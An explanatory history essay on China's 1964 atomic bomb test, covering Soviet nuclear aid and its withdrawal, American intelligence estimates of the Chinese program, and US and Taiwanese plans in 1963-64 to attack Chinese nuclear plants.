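# China's 1964 nuclear test and the limits of stabilization between two superpowers

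## What was the two-power order that China's bomb fell outside?

On 16 October 1964 the People's Republic of China exploded an atomic bomb at Lop Nur, a desert test site in its far western region of Xinjiang. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons before it: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China was by far the poorest of the five and on bad terms with both superpowers. Its test came just as the superpowers were beginning to bring some order to their nuclear rivalry.

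The United States and the Soviet Union began building this order after the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. For thirteen days the two governments came close to war while their messages took hours to arrive. Moscow then withdrew the missiles. In June 1963 the two sides agreed to install a direct teletype link between their capitals, the "hotline", so that their leaders could reach each other quickly in a crisis. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Neither step removed any weapons. Both are examples of two-power stabilization, meaning the agreements, channels and habits by which two rivals lower the risk of war or disaster between themselves. A third party here is a state or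 other actor whose capabilities matter to the two powers but which is not bound by their arrangement.

The agreements rested on the fear of retaliation. A country has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines are the clearest example, because an attacker who destroys every airfield and silo on land still has to find them. A newcomer with one or two bombs and a handful of known factories has no such capability, so a rival might consider attacking it. Such an attack would be preventive, meant to stop the newcomer from gaining a capability later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since it came years before Iraq could have had a weapon. A preemptive attack responds to an assault thought to be imminent. The usual example is June 1967, when Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force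 on the ground while Egyptian troops massed near Israel's border, though historians still argue over how imminent an Egyptian assault was.

### An ally that wanted its own bomb

Extended deterrence is a nuclear power's promise to defend an ally, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. China had had such a promise from the Soviet Union since 1950. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012), a history based on Chinese and Russian archives, traces how it came about. Mao Zedong, the leader of the new communist state, went to Moscow to negotiate an alliance, and Stalin showed him a film of the first Soviet atomic test. The resulting treaty obliged each country to help the other against invasion "with all means at its disposal", a phrase the Soviet drafters used to allude to the bomb. Mao came away more determined to have his own bomb.

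A crisis over Taiwan turned the wish for a bomb into a program. The Nationalist government, which had lost the Chinese civil war in 1949, still held Taiwan and some small islands close to the mainland. On 3 September 1954, Chinese artillery shelled one of these islands, Jinmen (Quemoy in older books). The United States backed the Nationalists and threatened China with nuclear attack. On 15 January 1955, during the crisis, Mao and his senior colleagues met to discuss new uranium finds and heard reports from the minister of geology and a leading physicist. They then approved a nuclear weapons program, code-named 02.

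Fifteen months later Mao (1956), in *Talk by Mao Zedong at an Enlarged Meeting*, gave the party's Politburo his reason: "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing." To pay for it, he wanted to cut military spending from 30 percent of the state budget to about 20 and put the money into factories. He said that anyone who would not accept the cut did not really want the bomb. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, add that Mao also wanted prestige. He knew that he could not cancel out American nuclear strength, but he thought that even a few weapons would raise China's standing. The American threats probably explain the timing of the decision better than the desire for a bomb, since the party's secret service had begun recruiting overseas Chinese scientists who knew about rockets and nuclear energy as early as 1946.

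### Soviet help and its withdrawal

Mao had already sought Soviet help. In October 1954, he told Nikita Khrushchev, who was visiting Beijing while competing to succeed Stalin, that he was interested in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev, caught off guard, answered that Soviet protection made a Chinese program unnecessary, and offered a small research reactor instead. Over the next few years, Soviet geologists helped China prospect for uranium, Soviet engineers worked on the reactor and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) outside Beijing, and Chinese physicists trained at a joint institute at Dubna, near Moscow. Officially, all of this was for peaceful purposes, but according to Shen and Xia, Mao intended from the outset to use it to build weapons.

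In June 1957 rivals in the Soviet leadership tried to unseat Khrushchev and failed. He still needed the backing of other communist parties, and in early July he sent an envoy to ask Mao for his support, which Mao gave. By the end of July the Soviet government, which had been reluctant to help with missiles and had said nothing about bombs, declared itself willing to help with both. On 15 October 1957 the two governments signed an accord in which the Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, industrial equipment for enriching uranium, sample missiles, and help with designing a test site.

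Historians dispute why Khrushchev agreed. Victor Gobarev attributed it to a romantic faith in world revolution and to the value Khrushchev placed on the alliance. Shen and Xia think he was returning a political favor. Their case rests largely on timing, but the timing is suggestive. Soviet aid expanded in 1954 and 1957, when Khrushchev was weak at home, and shrank once he was secure.

The bargain was awkward from the start, because Moscow was also seeking a test ban with Washington and London. It wanted China's public support for its disarmament proposals, which Beijing gave until the late 1950s, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. Moscow gave nuclear aid in return, but a Chinese bomb would damage the talks that China's support was meant to help. Moscow tried to manage this conflict by keeping the aid secret and limiting it. Soviet weapons scientists in China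 could lecture only on a 1951 bomb design, and each could cover only the part he had been responsible for.

In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen again, this time without consulting its ally. Khrushchev twice declared in public that Soviet nuclear weapons protected China, but he privately feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. A smaller quarrel, over an American Sidewinder air-to-air missile that had come down unexploded in China, made things worse. Soviet engineers badly wanted to see the missile, but the Chinese stalled for months, and when they handed it over the heat-seeking sensor was missing. Meanwhile, Soviet officials found fault with the storeroom that China had built for the promised teaching model. According to one Russian recollection, the model itself was held in sealed, guarded rail cars for about half a year, pending an order that never came.

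On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to the Chinese that it would hold back the model and the technical data for the time being. Its stated reason was that Western governments might break off the test-ban talks in Geneva if they learned of the transfer. At the end of the letter, in the translation published by the Wilson Center (1959), Moscow promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the entire socialist camp if war broke out. China was to go without a bomb for now and depend on extended deterrence, which Mao had decided not to rely on.

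It is unclear how far the test ban was the real reason. Khrushchev had been stalling since the shelling of Jinmen, which Shen and Xia treat as the breaking point. But Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing, later recalled that Chinese displeasure over the test-ban talks had also strained the alliance. Whatever Khrushchev's main reason was, the Chinese now had it in writing that Moscow put an understanding with Washington ahead of their bomb.

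By 23 August 1960 the last Soviet specialists in the Chinese nuclear industry had gone home, taking important blueprints with them. Nine of the thirty industrial projects that Moscow had promised to help build were complete. The Chinese code-named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter, and gave themselves eight years, but needed only a little over five. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet aid, and that its withdrawal slowed the work considerably but did not stop it. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, thought that breaking the promise was a blunder because it came too late to stop the project and cost Moscow its leverage. If he was right, Moscow, the only government that had supplied China's program, had little left to withhold by the time it signed the test ban.

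By then the quarrel was public. On 14 July 1963, as negotiators gathered in Moscow to settle the treaty, the Soviet party issued a statement saying that the atomic bomb "does not adhere to the class principle" (Clemens 1965, *Moscow and Arms Control*). It was aimed at the Chinese leadership. Mao Zedong had told a Moscow conference in 1957 that if nuclear war killed half of mankind, the other half would live under socialism. Beijing rejected the treaty. Luo Ruiqing, the chief of the Chinese general staff, had said in 1961 that China would not let a test ban "cheat" it of a nuclear arsenal, according to a CIA bulletin reproduced in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr 2014). In 1963 Premier Zhou Enlai called instead for a meeting of all heads of state on the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, according to *The Strange Story of Russia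 and China's 1960s Nuclear Weapons Break-Up* in The National Interest.

### Uranium or plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs a material whose atoms split in a fast, self-sustaining chain reaction, and in the 1950s there were two established ways to get that material. American estimates of China's progress later depended on the choice between them.

One way is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive reaction. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can, and a weapon requires roughly 90 percent. The two forms are almost identical chemically, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight. In gaseous diffusion, engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pump it through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. At best, each pass multiplies the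 ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by the square root of the ratio of the two molecular weights, √(352/349), or about 1.0043. Because this is an increase of less than half a percent, a plant needs thousands of stages in a row and a great deal of electricity.

The other way is to make plutonium. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Technicians then dissolve the used fuel and separate out the plutonium chemically. This is dangerous, but it avoids the slow work of separating nearly identical atoms. Burr and Richelson point out that a simple first bomb also takes considerably less plutonium than uranium. Every earlier nuclear power had tested a plutonium device first, and American analysts expected China to do the same.

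China set out to build both kinds of plant. In 1958 it began work on a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou, in the northwestern province of Gansu, and in February 1960 it broke ground for a plutonium reactor at Jiuquan, in the same province. Neither was ready when the Soviet specialists left. Five of them had been installing equipment at Lanzhou until July 1960, but Moscow had not shared the advanced technology of the diffusion barrier, according to a technical study by Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng that Shen and Xia draw on. Chinese officials shut down the unfinished plutonium plant and carried on at Lanzhou. The 1964 test depended on that decision. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018), Lanzhou delivered its first highly enriched uranium in January 1964, while Jiuquan, once work had resumed, produced no weapons-grade plutonium until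 September 1968.

### The test of 16 October 1964

EBSCO's *China Explodes Its First Nuclear Bomb* outlines how the Chinese designers set off their uranium by implosion. They surrounded a small sphere of the metal with chemical explosives and fired these in a carefully timed sequence, so that the blast squeezed the sphere and started the chain reaction. In November 1963 they tested everything except the uranium core. Eleven months later they detonated the complete device on top of a 330-foot steel tower at Lop Nur. It yielded 22 kilotons, equivalent to 22,000 tons of TNT and somewhat more than the Hiroshima bomb. Beijing announced the test the same day and pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

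On 3 October, in one of his last conversations with foreign visitors, Khrushchev told a group of Japanese parliamentarians that the Chinese were able to explode a bomb because his government had given them technology and equipment and taught them how. On 14 October, two days before the Chinese test, his colleagues removed him and made Leonid Brezhnev head of the party. Foreign governments had to take in a new nuclear power and a new Soviet leadership in the same week, without knowing whether the new Soviet leaders would make peace with China.

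None of the arrangements of 1963 covered China. It had tested its bomb in the atmosphere, which the Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited, but it had never signed the treaty and so did not violate it. No hotline ran to Beijing. Washington did not recognize the government there, and the Nationalists on Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations. China's 1950 alliance with the Soviet Union was still in force on paper, but Moscow could no longer count on being consulted before China opened fire. France had also built a bomb and refused the treaty, but it belonged to NATO, and American planners did not fear a war with it. China had fought American troops in Korea and might fight them again over Taiwan. It had tested only one device, and American spy planes and satellites could photograph its few plants. It had no second-strike capability, so its arsenal was most tempting to attack while it was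 new. The two superpowers could keep all their 1963 promises to each other and still have no say in what China tested, whom it helped or how it behaved in the next crisis, including one that might draw both of them in.

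## What did Washington fear, and how much did it know?

On 10 January 1963, less than three months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told CIA director John McCone that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear program were the two issues foremost in Kennedy's mind. According to Bundy, as quoted by Burr and Richelson, the president thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that "it would be intolerable". Later that month Kennedy told his National Security Council that the Chinese would be America's "major antagonists of the late 60's and beyond". Walt Rostow, one of his advisers, recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be the worst event of the decade.

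McCone admitted that the CIA knew very little for certain about China's progress, and no one in the government had yet written a thorough study of what a Chinese bomb would change. Washington's fears came instead from Mao's talk about nuclear war and from guesses about how the rest of Asia would react.

### Mao on surviving a nuclear war

A nuclear threat deters only a leader who fears the consequences. Mao's remark in Moscow in 1957 about half of mankind surviving a nuclear war suggested that he did not fear them. The remark reads a little differently in context. Mao (1957), in *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech*, was addressing delegates from 68 communist and workers' parties shortly after the Soviet Union had launched the first two satellites. He mostly argued that the communist side was now ahead. He concluded that it needed fifteen years of peace, in which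 the Soviet Union would overtake the United States and China would overtake Britain.

Mao then turned to the worst case, in which the West started a war now. China had only grenades, and the bomb belonged to its "elder brother", the Soviet Union. Perhaps a third of the world's 2.7 billion people would die, he said, though he thought that figure too low. He called this very scary but added that "it would not be that bad even if it were a half". He argued that others would have forced the war on the communist countries, imperialism would be gone, and the population would recover within fifty or a hundred years. He had made the same argument to Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, and found him more pessimistic.

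Mao was describing a war that he hoped to avoid and that someone else would have started. Even so, he did say that the death of half of mankind would be bearable. A harsher version reached Washington, apparently from a Soviet official. According to Burr, the CIA's daily bulletin of 2 March 1963 carried a statement that Chinese leaders expected nuclear war to destroy capitalism and leave Chinese survivors to build a new world. Moscow and Beijing were quarreling by then, so a Soviet official had reason to make Mao look reckless.

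In September and October 1963 the columnist Stewart Alsop, who had access to Kennedy and his advisers, publicized this fear in the *Saturday Evening Post*. He wrote about the "madness of Mao Tse-tung" and reported that the president's inner circle had agreed in principle to keep China from becoming a nuclear power by whatever means. He called destroying the Chinese plants a "technically easy problem". His case depended on both claims, because a mad leader could not be deterred and there was little reason to delay an easy attack. The documents that Burr and Richelson collected show that officials studied such attacks, but they do not show a decision to carry one out.

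### What a test might do to Asia

Other officials worried less about Mao's sanity than about how China's neighbors would react to a bomb. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, predicted that a Chinese bomb would spread fear of war and increase the pressure for "accommodation" with Beijing. According to a State Department report that September, a test would raise Asian estimates of Chinese military power and make China's economic model look successful. Governments in the region might then conclude that communism was winning and loosen their ties with Washington, so China could gain influence without ever using the bomb.

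The same officials also feared that more countries would build nuclear weapons. CIA analysts wrote in January 1961 that if China or Israel went nuclear, their rivals might follow, and that even a few more nuclear states would make every crisis more dangerous. But measures to ease one fear could worsen the other. George McGhee, then head of the State Department's Policy Planning Council, proposed in 1961 that the United States encourage India to test a bomb first, so that a noncommunist Asian country would "beat Communist China to the punch". *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reports that Air Force planners had already gone further and wanted to disperse nuclear weapons to American allies and other friendly countries in the region, including India. Secretary of State Dean Rusk vetoed even a quiet first approach to the Indians, writing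 that helping one more country get the bomb would start the United States down "a jungle path from which I see no exit".

In September 1962, Rusk instead approved a propaganda campaign. Officials were to stress American strength and suggest that China was behind schedule, in the hope that Asians would respond to a test by asking why it had taken so long. CIA officers would write articles for overseas newspapers to print without naming the source.

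American analysts also disagreed about whether China might use a bomb. In 1962 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a think tank under contract to the Pentagon, produced a study called PACIFICA. One contributor, the Air Force general John Cary, thought that a nuclear China might overestimate its strength and escalate a conflict to nuclear war. He also warned that its exposed weapons might invite an American strike. The same year, analysts at RAND, a research corporation that the Air Force had set up, expected Chinese policy to remain "cautious and rational". The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with RAND in May 1963.

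The most extreme forecast came on 7 October 1964, nine days before the test, when officials in the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs projected that by 1975 China would be able to destroy San Francisco, Chicago, New York and Washington. By 1980, they wrote, Americans would have to think in terms of 100 million dead whenever a serious conflict with China threatened. Burr calls their paper an outlier. The officials assumed that the Chinese arsenal would grow quickly for fifteen years, and they were estimating how many people a war might kill, not how likely China was to start one.

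### Robert Johnson's argument from asymmetry

By then the State Department had worked out the opposite case in detail. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the Policy Planning Council, drafted more than 200 pages in the first half of 1963. He consulted officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies and finished a version half as long on 15 October. *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (Johnson 1963) dealt mainly with a regional force that could hit targets in Asia but not the United States. Johnson concluded that such a force would not change "the real relations of power".

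Johnson began by noting that American nuclear forces could strike China, while China would be unable to strike the United States for many years. Chinese weapons might seriously damage American bases in Asia, but the nuclear forces Washington already kept in the region could destroy China as a modern state. Johnson called this asymmetry the most important single fact about the military situation. He concluded that China would be most unlikely to use nuclear weapons first, because even a successful first strike would bring a nuclear attack on China itself. He made one exception, for a serious attack on the mainland, and thought that deterring such an attack was the only direct military use the bomb would have for Beijing.

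Johnson then considered how the weapons would affect China's own safety. Its first bombers and missiles would have little protection, so an American president facing major Chinese aggression would have good reason to strike them. Cary had seen this vulnerability as a danger, but Johnson thought it could make Beijing more careful about starting or exploiting a crisis, since the Chinese would have to take the risk of a strike into account.

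One objection was that a Chinese bomb would end the control the United States had over how far a war in Asia escalated, which came from being the only country able to use nuclear weapons there. Johnson answered that this control had never amounted to much. Using nuclear weapons in Asia would do the United States so much political damage that the threat was already weak. It might also lead to a confrontation with the Soviet Union. Nuclear weapons were also largely irrelevant to guerrilla warfare, which was partly why the communists had chosen it. The real loss would be Washington's freedom, in some circumstances, to attack mainland China with nuclear weapons at little risk of nuclear retaliation.

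He checked the military logic against a RAND study of hypothetical wars. In the hardest case, China had a hundred weapons with good means of delivering them and struck first. The nuclear forces that the United States already planned to keep in the Pacific, somewhat enlarged, could still destroy enough of the remaining Chinese weapons to end the serious threat to the American position there.

Johnson's argument assumed that Chinese leaders would see the risks as he did, so he also looked at how they had behaved. He found them prudent in their use of force and no readier than Moscow to run large military risks, though he believed they thought guerrilla wars and border clashes less likely to lead to nuclear war than Moscow did. He also saw a double standard in how they urged the Soviet Union to be bolder while recognizing the limits of their own power. Mao's Moscow speech fits that description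 fairly well, since the Soviet Union was then the only communist country with nuclear weapons.

Johnson expected China to use the bomb to strengthen its political pressure and to blur the difference between a test and a usable arsenal. He also thought it likely that Beijing would try some limited military action to see whether the bomb held the Americans back. His example was the islands off the Chinese coast, which China had shelled in the 1950s. The American commitment to defend them was vague, and European allies and much of the American public did not support it. A nuclear confrontation there could divide the United States from its allies even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Johnson recommended that Washington reassure its Asian allies, keep enough conventional force at hand to answer a probe, and react calmly when the test came.

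Rusk liked the study. Kennedy, who was assassinated five weeks after Johnson finished it, probably never saw it. Bundy was harder to persuade. In April 1964 he and a colleague complained that a summary of Johnson's thinking "defused the issue too much". They thought a Chinese bomb would have far greater political consequences than the summary allowed.

In December 1964, George Rathjens, an official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, attacked the argument from asymmetry in a paper for a presidential committee on nuclear proliferation. He argued that losing two or three of its top cities would do far more harm to the United States than to China. The point has some force, because China was still mostly rural. Johnson had compared the total damage each side could do, and by that measure the United States was far ahead. If Rathjens was right, a few Chinese missiles might be enough to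 make an American president hesitate, however many the United States had.

Johnson had anticipated part of this. He granted that the Chinese might see some deterrent value in a small intercontinental force, because Americans would hesitate to risk such damage over a marginal issue. But he thought the threat would be hard to believe as long as China was so unlikely to shoot first. His answer is more convincing for a Chinese threat made to win a minor gain than for one made to defend the mainland, where he himself expected Beijing to be most willing to use the bomb. China could not hit an American city in 1964, so the dispute was about the future.

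### Looking for a plutonium plant

Intelligence analysts tried to work out when China would have a bomb while officials argued about what it would do with one. By December 1960 the United States had flown only two successful missions of CORONA, its main photographic satellite program. It flew another 24 between January 1961 and June 1963. Starting in 1961, Chinese Nationalist pilots also flew American U-2 spy planes from Taiwan over the mainland. A CORONA satellite photographed Lop Nur in December 1961, but no one in Washington recognized it as a future test site.

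The analysts expected a plutonium bomb, so they looked for a reactor. In March 1963 a U-2 photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. It resembled a French plutonium plant, and the analysts concluded it held a small air-cooled reactor and equipment for extracting plutonium. Burr and Richelson instead identify the complex as a fuel plant that made uranium tetrafluoride, a material used in producing enriched uranium.

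American officials knew by 1963 that Lanzhou was a gaseous diffusion plant, but they wrongly thought it was too small to produce weapons-grade uranium. That July, officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported that it could hold about 1,800 compressor stages, while weapons-grade uranium required 4,000.

A rough calculation shows why this seemed decisive. Natural uranium contains about 0.0072 atoms of uranium-235 for each atom of uranium-238. At 90 percent enrichment the ratio is 9, which is 1,250 times higher. Each stage multiplies the ratio by 1.0043 at best, so reaching 90 percent takes at least ln(1,250)/ln(1.0043), or about 1,660 stages. A working plant needs at least twice as many, because its barriers are imperfect and it has to draw off a product. If a plant needs 4,000 stages to reach 90 percent, 1,800 of the same stages would reach only about 15 percent, far short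 of weapons grade.

Photographs also showed a hydroelectric station under construction nearby, which the analysts thought would power the plant. Taiwan's intelligence service reported that Lanzhou was already active in 1963, but apparently nobody in Washington believed it. The plant was only months from delivering its first weapons-grade uranium.

According to accounts by Burr and Richelson, American forecasts of the first test moved back and forth. A "joint estimate" here is one the CIA director issued on behalf of all the intelligence agencies.

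| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of first test |
|---|---|---|
| December 1960 | Joint estimate | Most probably 1963 |
| February 1961 | Air Force | Possibly late 1961 |
| April 1962 | Joint estimate | Probably after 1963, perhaps by several years |
| December 1962 | Air Force, dissenting from a draft joint estimate | 1963 or 1964 |
| July 1963 | Joint estimate | Early 1964 at the soonest, more likely late 1964 or 1965 |
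| 26 August 1964 | Joint estimate | After the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | CIA scientific intelligence | Within six to eight months |

The forecast of July 1963 was about right, although the analysts had reached it by counting forward from when they believed a plutonium reactor at Baotou had started. Their forecast a year later was less accurate, even though they had better photographs. In early August 1964, CORONA pictures of Lop Nur showed a tower and sites for instruments. The analysts correctly concluded that this was a nuclear test site and could be ready in two months, but they still predicted that China would not test before the end of the year.

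Their reasoning was consistent. They assumed the bomb would need plutonium, and the only source they knew of was Baotou, which they now believed had started up in early 1964. A finished device would take at least eighteen months from then, so the earliest possible date was the middle of 1965. They saw that it was odd to prepare a test site so far ahead of the bomb, but thought the Chinese might have allowed extra time because Lop Nur was remote and hard to supply. They dismissed Lanzhou as behind schedule, but considered the possibility of an undiscovered plant or a foreign supplier. The passage on the supplier is still largely blacked out, and Burr and Richelson infer that it concerned France.

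Several people disagreed with the CIA's analysts. Two nuclear advisers, Albert and Richard Latter, complained to the agency's head of science that the analysts were "screwing up" by assuming that China's bomb would use plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that the Chinese would have put up the test tower without planning to test. He also took seriously an agent's report that Zhou Enlai had told the leader of Mali to expect a test in October. On 11 September the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said that China could test at almost any time. In mid-September the CIA's director, John McCone, went further than his analysts and told NATO's council that the test would come within sixty days. On 29 September the State Department announced that a test might occur soon.

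On 15 October the CIA's scientific intelligence office gave up the August forecast. The test site was ready, and flights to and from the area had resumed after a year's pause. The office had also decided that the reactor at Baotou might have started earlier than it had thought, though the material for the bomb did not come from Baotou. It wrote that a test could come at any time but predicted one within six to eight months, and China exploded its bomb the next day.

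American aircraft flying from Japan flew more than thirty sorties to gather debris from the test, which included fuel the bomb had not split. On 20 October Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the cabinet that the debris contained uranium-235, which had surprised the commission. Burr (2000), in *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program*, adds that Seaborg later described the device as more sophisticated in design than the Hiroshima bomb, which had also used uranium. At first nobody in Washington could explain where the uranium had come from. State Department analysts doubted that the Lanzhou plant had run long enough to make it and found it hard to imagine that Moscow had supplied it. In late November the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that it had come from Lanzhou, and in December infrared sensors on a U-2 confirmed that the plant was running.

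### Errors about capability and errors about intentions

The mistakes about plutonium, Baotou and Lanzhou all concerned China's capability, and by August 1964 they had made its progress look slower than it was. Estimates of Chinese missiles erred in both directions. Johnson thought China was unlikely to deploy a medium-range missile before 1967, but China began deploying one in the autumn of 1966, and American intelligence missed it. Later in the decade, analysts expected China to have intercontinental missiles by the early 1970s, but according to Burr it had none in service until 1981. The Pentagon's forecast for 1980 was therefore wrong about capability, whatever China intended.

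The specialists judged China's intentions better than the White House did. In the joint estimate of July 1963, they predicted that China would not turn to general military aggression or accept much greater military risks, because its leaders would know how limited their arsenal was. They also expected the Chinese to feel stronger and become more assertive, and the acting head of State Department intelligence objected in a footnote that the two predictions seemed to conflict. The draft also said that China might "embark on radical new external courses". Richard Ewing, who worked in the same bureau, wanted this paragraph removed. He called it a "saving" paragraph, which would let the agencies claim they had warned of something they did not expect. Some version of it stayed in, so a reader who feared a reckless China could still find support in an estimate that mostly predicted caution.

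Burr and Richelson judge that the prediction of caution proved far more accurate than Kennedy's and Bundy's fears. Johnson made that prediction while accepting the same faulty intelligence as everyone else. He thought Lanzhou would not produce enriched uranium before 1966, and probably not until 1968 or later. The mistake did not undermine his argument, which rested on the gap between the Chinese and American arsenals. That gap would be enormous whether China tested in 1964 or in 1968. An attack on the Chinese plants, however, required accurate intelligence. In 1964, while studying how the United States might carry one out, Johnson described Lanzhou as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable". A raid on Baotou alone would have missed the plant that was enriching the uranium for the bomb.

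## How close did the United States come to attacking China's nuclear sites?

Between 1963 and 1965, American officials planned a bombing attack on China's nuclear plants, studied a commando raid with Taiwan, and sounded out Moscow about helping. No document released so far shows Kennedy or his successor, Lyndon Johnson, ordering an attack. But the record of the covert planning is thin, and parts of it are still secret.

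### The Joint Chiefs' plans

In February 1963 Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States could persuade or force China to sign a nuclear test ban. They replied on 29 April with a report, which Burr and Richelson summarize. Its milder options included propaganda, more trade and food aid. The harsher ones included sabotage, a naval blockade, a Nationalist invasion of the mainland, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional bombing of the nuclear plants, and a tactical nuclear strike on one selected target.

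General Curtis LeMay, who had directed the firebombing of Japanese cities in 1945, signed the cover memo as acting chairman. Even he called it "unrealistic to use overt military force". China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it. If the United States acted alone, China might retaliate, the fighting might spread, and Washington would struggle to justify itself abroad. Soviet cooperation could make the difference between "escalation and quick acquiescence", but the Chiefs doubted that Moscow would be interested.

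But Nitze had asked how to get China into a treaty, and LeMay's worry about a broken treaty did not apply to an attack meant only to wreck the plants. On 31 July William Bundy, a Pentagon official and McGeorge Bundy's brother, secretly told the Chiefs to plan a conventional attack that would cause the most damage and the longest delay to the Chinese program. The next day Kennedy told reporters that the prospect of a nuclear China was a "menacing situation" and that he would like to take "some steps now" to make it less likely.

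The Chiefs answered on 14 December, after Kennedy's death. *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* (Los Angeles Times, 1998) reports that they judged a conventional attack feasible but recommended that the government also consider using nuclear weapons. The conventional plan called for many sorties (flights by single aircraft), which Burr and Richelson think is probably why the Chiefs raised the nuclear option. Burr and Richelson assume that nobody pursued the suggestion.

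### Chiang Ching-kuo's commandos

A raid from Taiwan looked like a way to attack China's nuclear plants without American bombers. In September 1963 General Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president Chiang Kai-shek and the head of its security services, came to Washington at the invitation of CIA director John McCone. He proposed that Nationalist commandos attack the plants with American transport and technical help. On 10 September he discussed airborne raids at CIA headquarters and then saw McGeorge Bundy, who told him that the United States was "very interested in whether something could be planned" to delay the Chinese program. Bundy wanted careful study first and warned against anything that might start a major war or push Beijing back toward Moscow.

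Kennedy was more skeptical when he met Chiang the next day. He asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men to a place as remote as Baotou, and whether the Chinese would simply shoot the planes down. Chiang answered that CIA officials had called the operation feasible. That may not have reassured Kennedy, who had heard something similar before the Bay of Pigs, the CIA's disastrous landing of Cuban exiles in 1961. He told Chiang he did not want another operation "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals", and that both governments needed better intelligence about the mainland.

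The two governments kept considering the idea after the meeting. McCone and Chiang agreed to set up a joint group to study raids on the nuclear sites, with any operation needing approval from the top of both governments. The group's records are not available. That autumn the Nationalists tried to find out whether the suspected reactor at Baotou was running, because a running reactor would have been off limits to attack. They sent a U-2 with an infrared camera, but the flight failed. On 18 November, four days before Kennedy died, General Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent his colleagues a paper on preventing or delaying a Chinese bomb. It was on the agenda for their next meeting as "Unconventional Warfare Program BRAVO". The paper is unavailable, and Burr and Richelson do not know whether a copy survives.

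### Robert Johnson's study of an attack

All this planning had gone ahead without a detailed civilian study of whether an attack made sense. Walt Rostow, who now headed the State Department's Policy Planning Council, had promised Rusk one and assigned it to Robert Johnson, who had just argued that a Chinese bomb would change little. Johnson took comments from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA, and finished *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Johnson, 1964) on 14 April. Rostow told the White House that the paper reflected a broad consensus among the agencies.

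Johnson ruled out a bare show of force, whether by the United States alone or jointly with the Soviet Union, as too politically damaging. An open attack would need a justification that other governments might accept. Without one, it would have to be covert. Rathjens (1964), in *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, later identified four methods in Johnson's discussion. Neither man examined a nuclear strike on the plants.

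| Method | What it could destroy | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional American air attack | Both known plants, though only a heavy attack would force China to rebuild from scratch | Hard to justify unless China had attacked a neighbor |
| Bombing by Taiwan's air force | Little, with the aircraft it had | No significant bomber force, and American help would be obvious |
| Ground attack by agents inside China | Nothing | No agents available |
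| Air-dropped sabotage team from Taiwan | Key equipment at one plant | Uncertain feasibility, and possible retaliation against Taiwan |

The sabotage team was the only covert method Johnson thought worth pursuing. A hundred men might overpower the guards at a plant and do some damage before the Chinese killed them. He noted that Nationalist landing teams regularly went on missions with almost no chance of survival. But a nuclear plant has built-in safeguards that make it hard to disable, and after one raid the Chinese would guard the other plants much more heavily. To stop production altogether, separate teams would have to strike every plant at the same time.

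To attack the plants, Washington had to know where they were. Johnson listed Baotou, which he believed was producing plutonium, and the unfinished plant at Lanzhou. Two other areas might also contain plutonium facilities. The United States expected to photograph all of China within a year, but analysts could still easily overlook something as small as a reactor. Johnson therefore warned that China might still test a bomb within a few years of a successful attack.

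He estimated that an attack would put the plants out of operation for "perhaps four to five" years at best. Unless Washington fundamentally changed the situation in Asia in that time, it would then have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. A longer delay would require destroying the laboratories and probably killing the scientists and engineers. Photographs could not identify the laboratories, which might look like any other building, and attacking scientists would be even harder to defend politically than attacking a factory.

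Johnson saw a case for attacking early, because other governments would increasingly accept China as a nuclear power after a test. Once China had a stockpile, the United States would also have to hit airfields and missile sites to be reasonably safe from retaliation. But before a test it was hard to claim that China had done anything to deserve an attack. Washington had also been telling Asian governments that a Chinese bomb would not matter much, so bombing the plants to prevent one would have been hard to justify.

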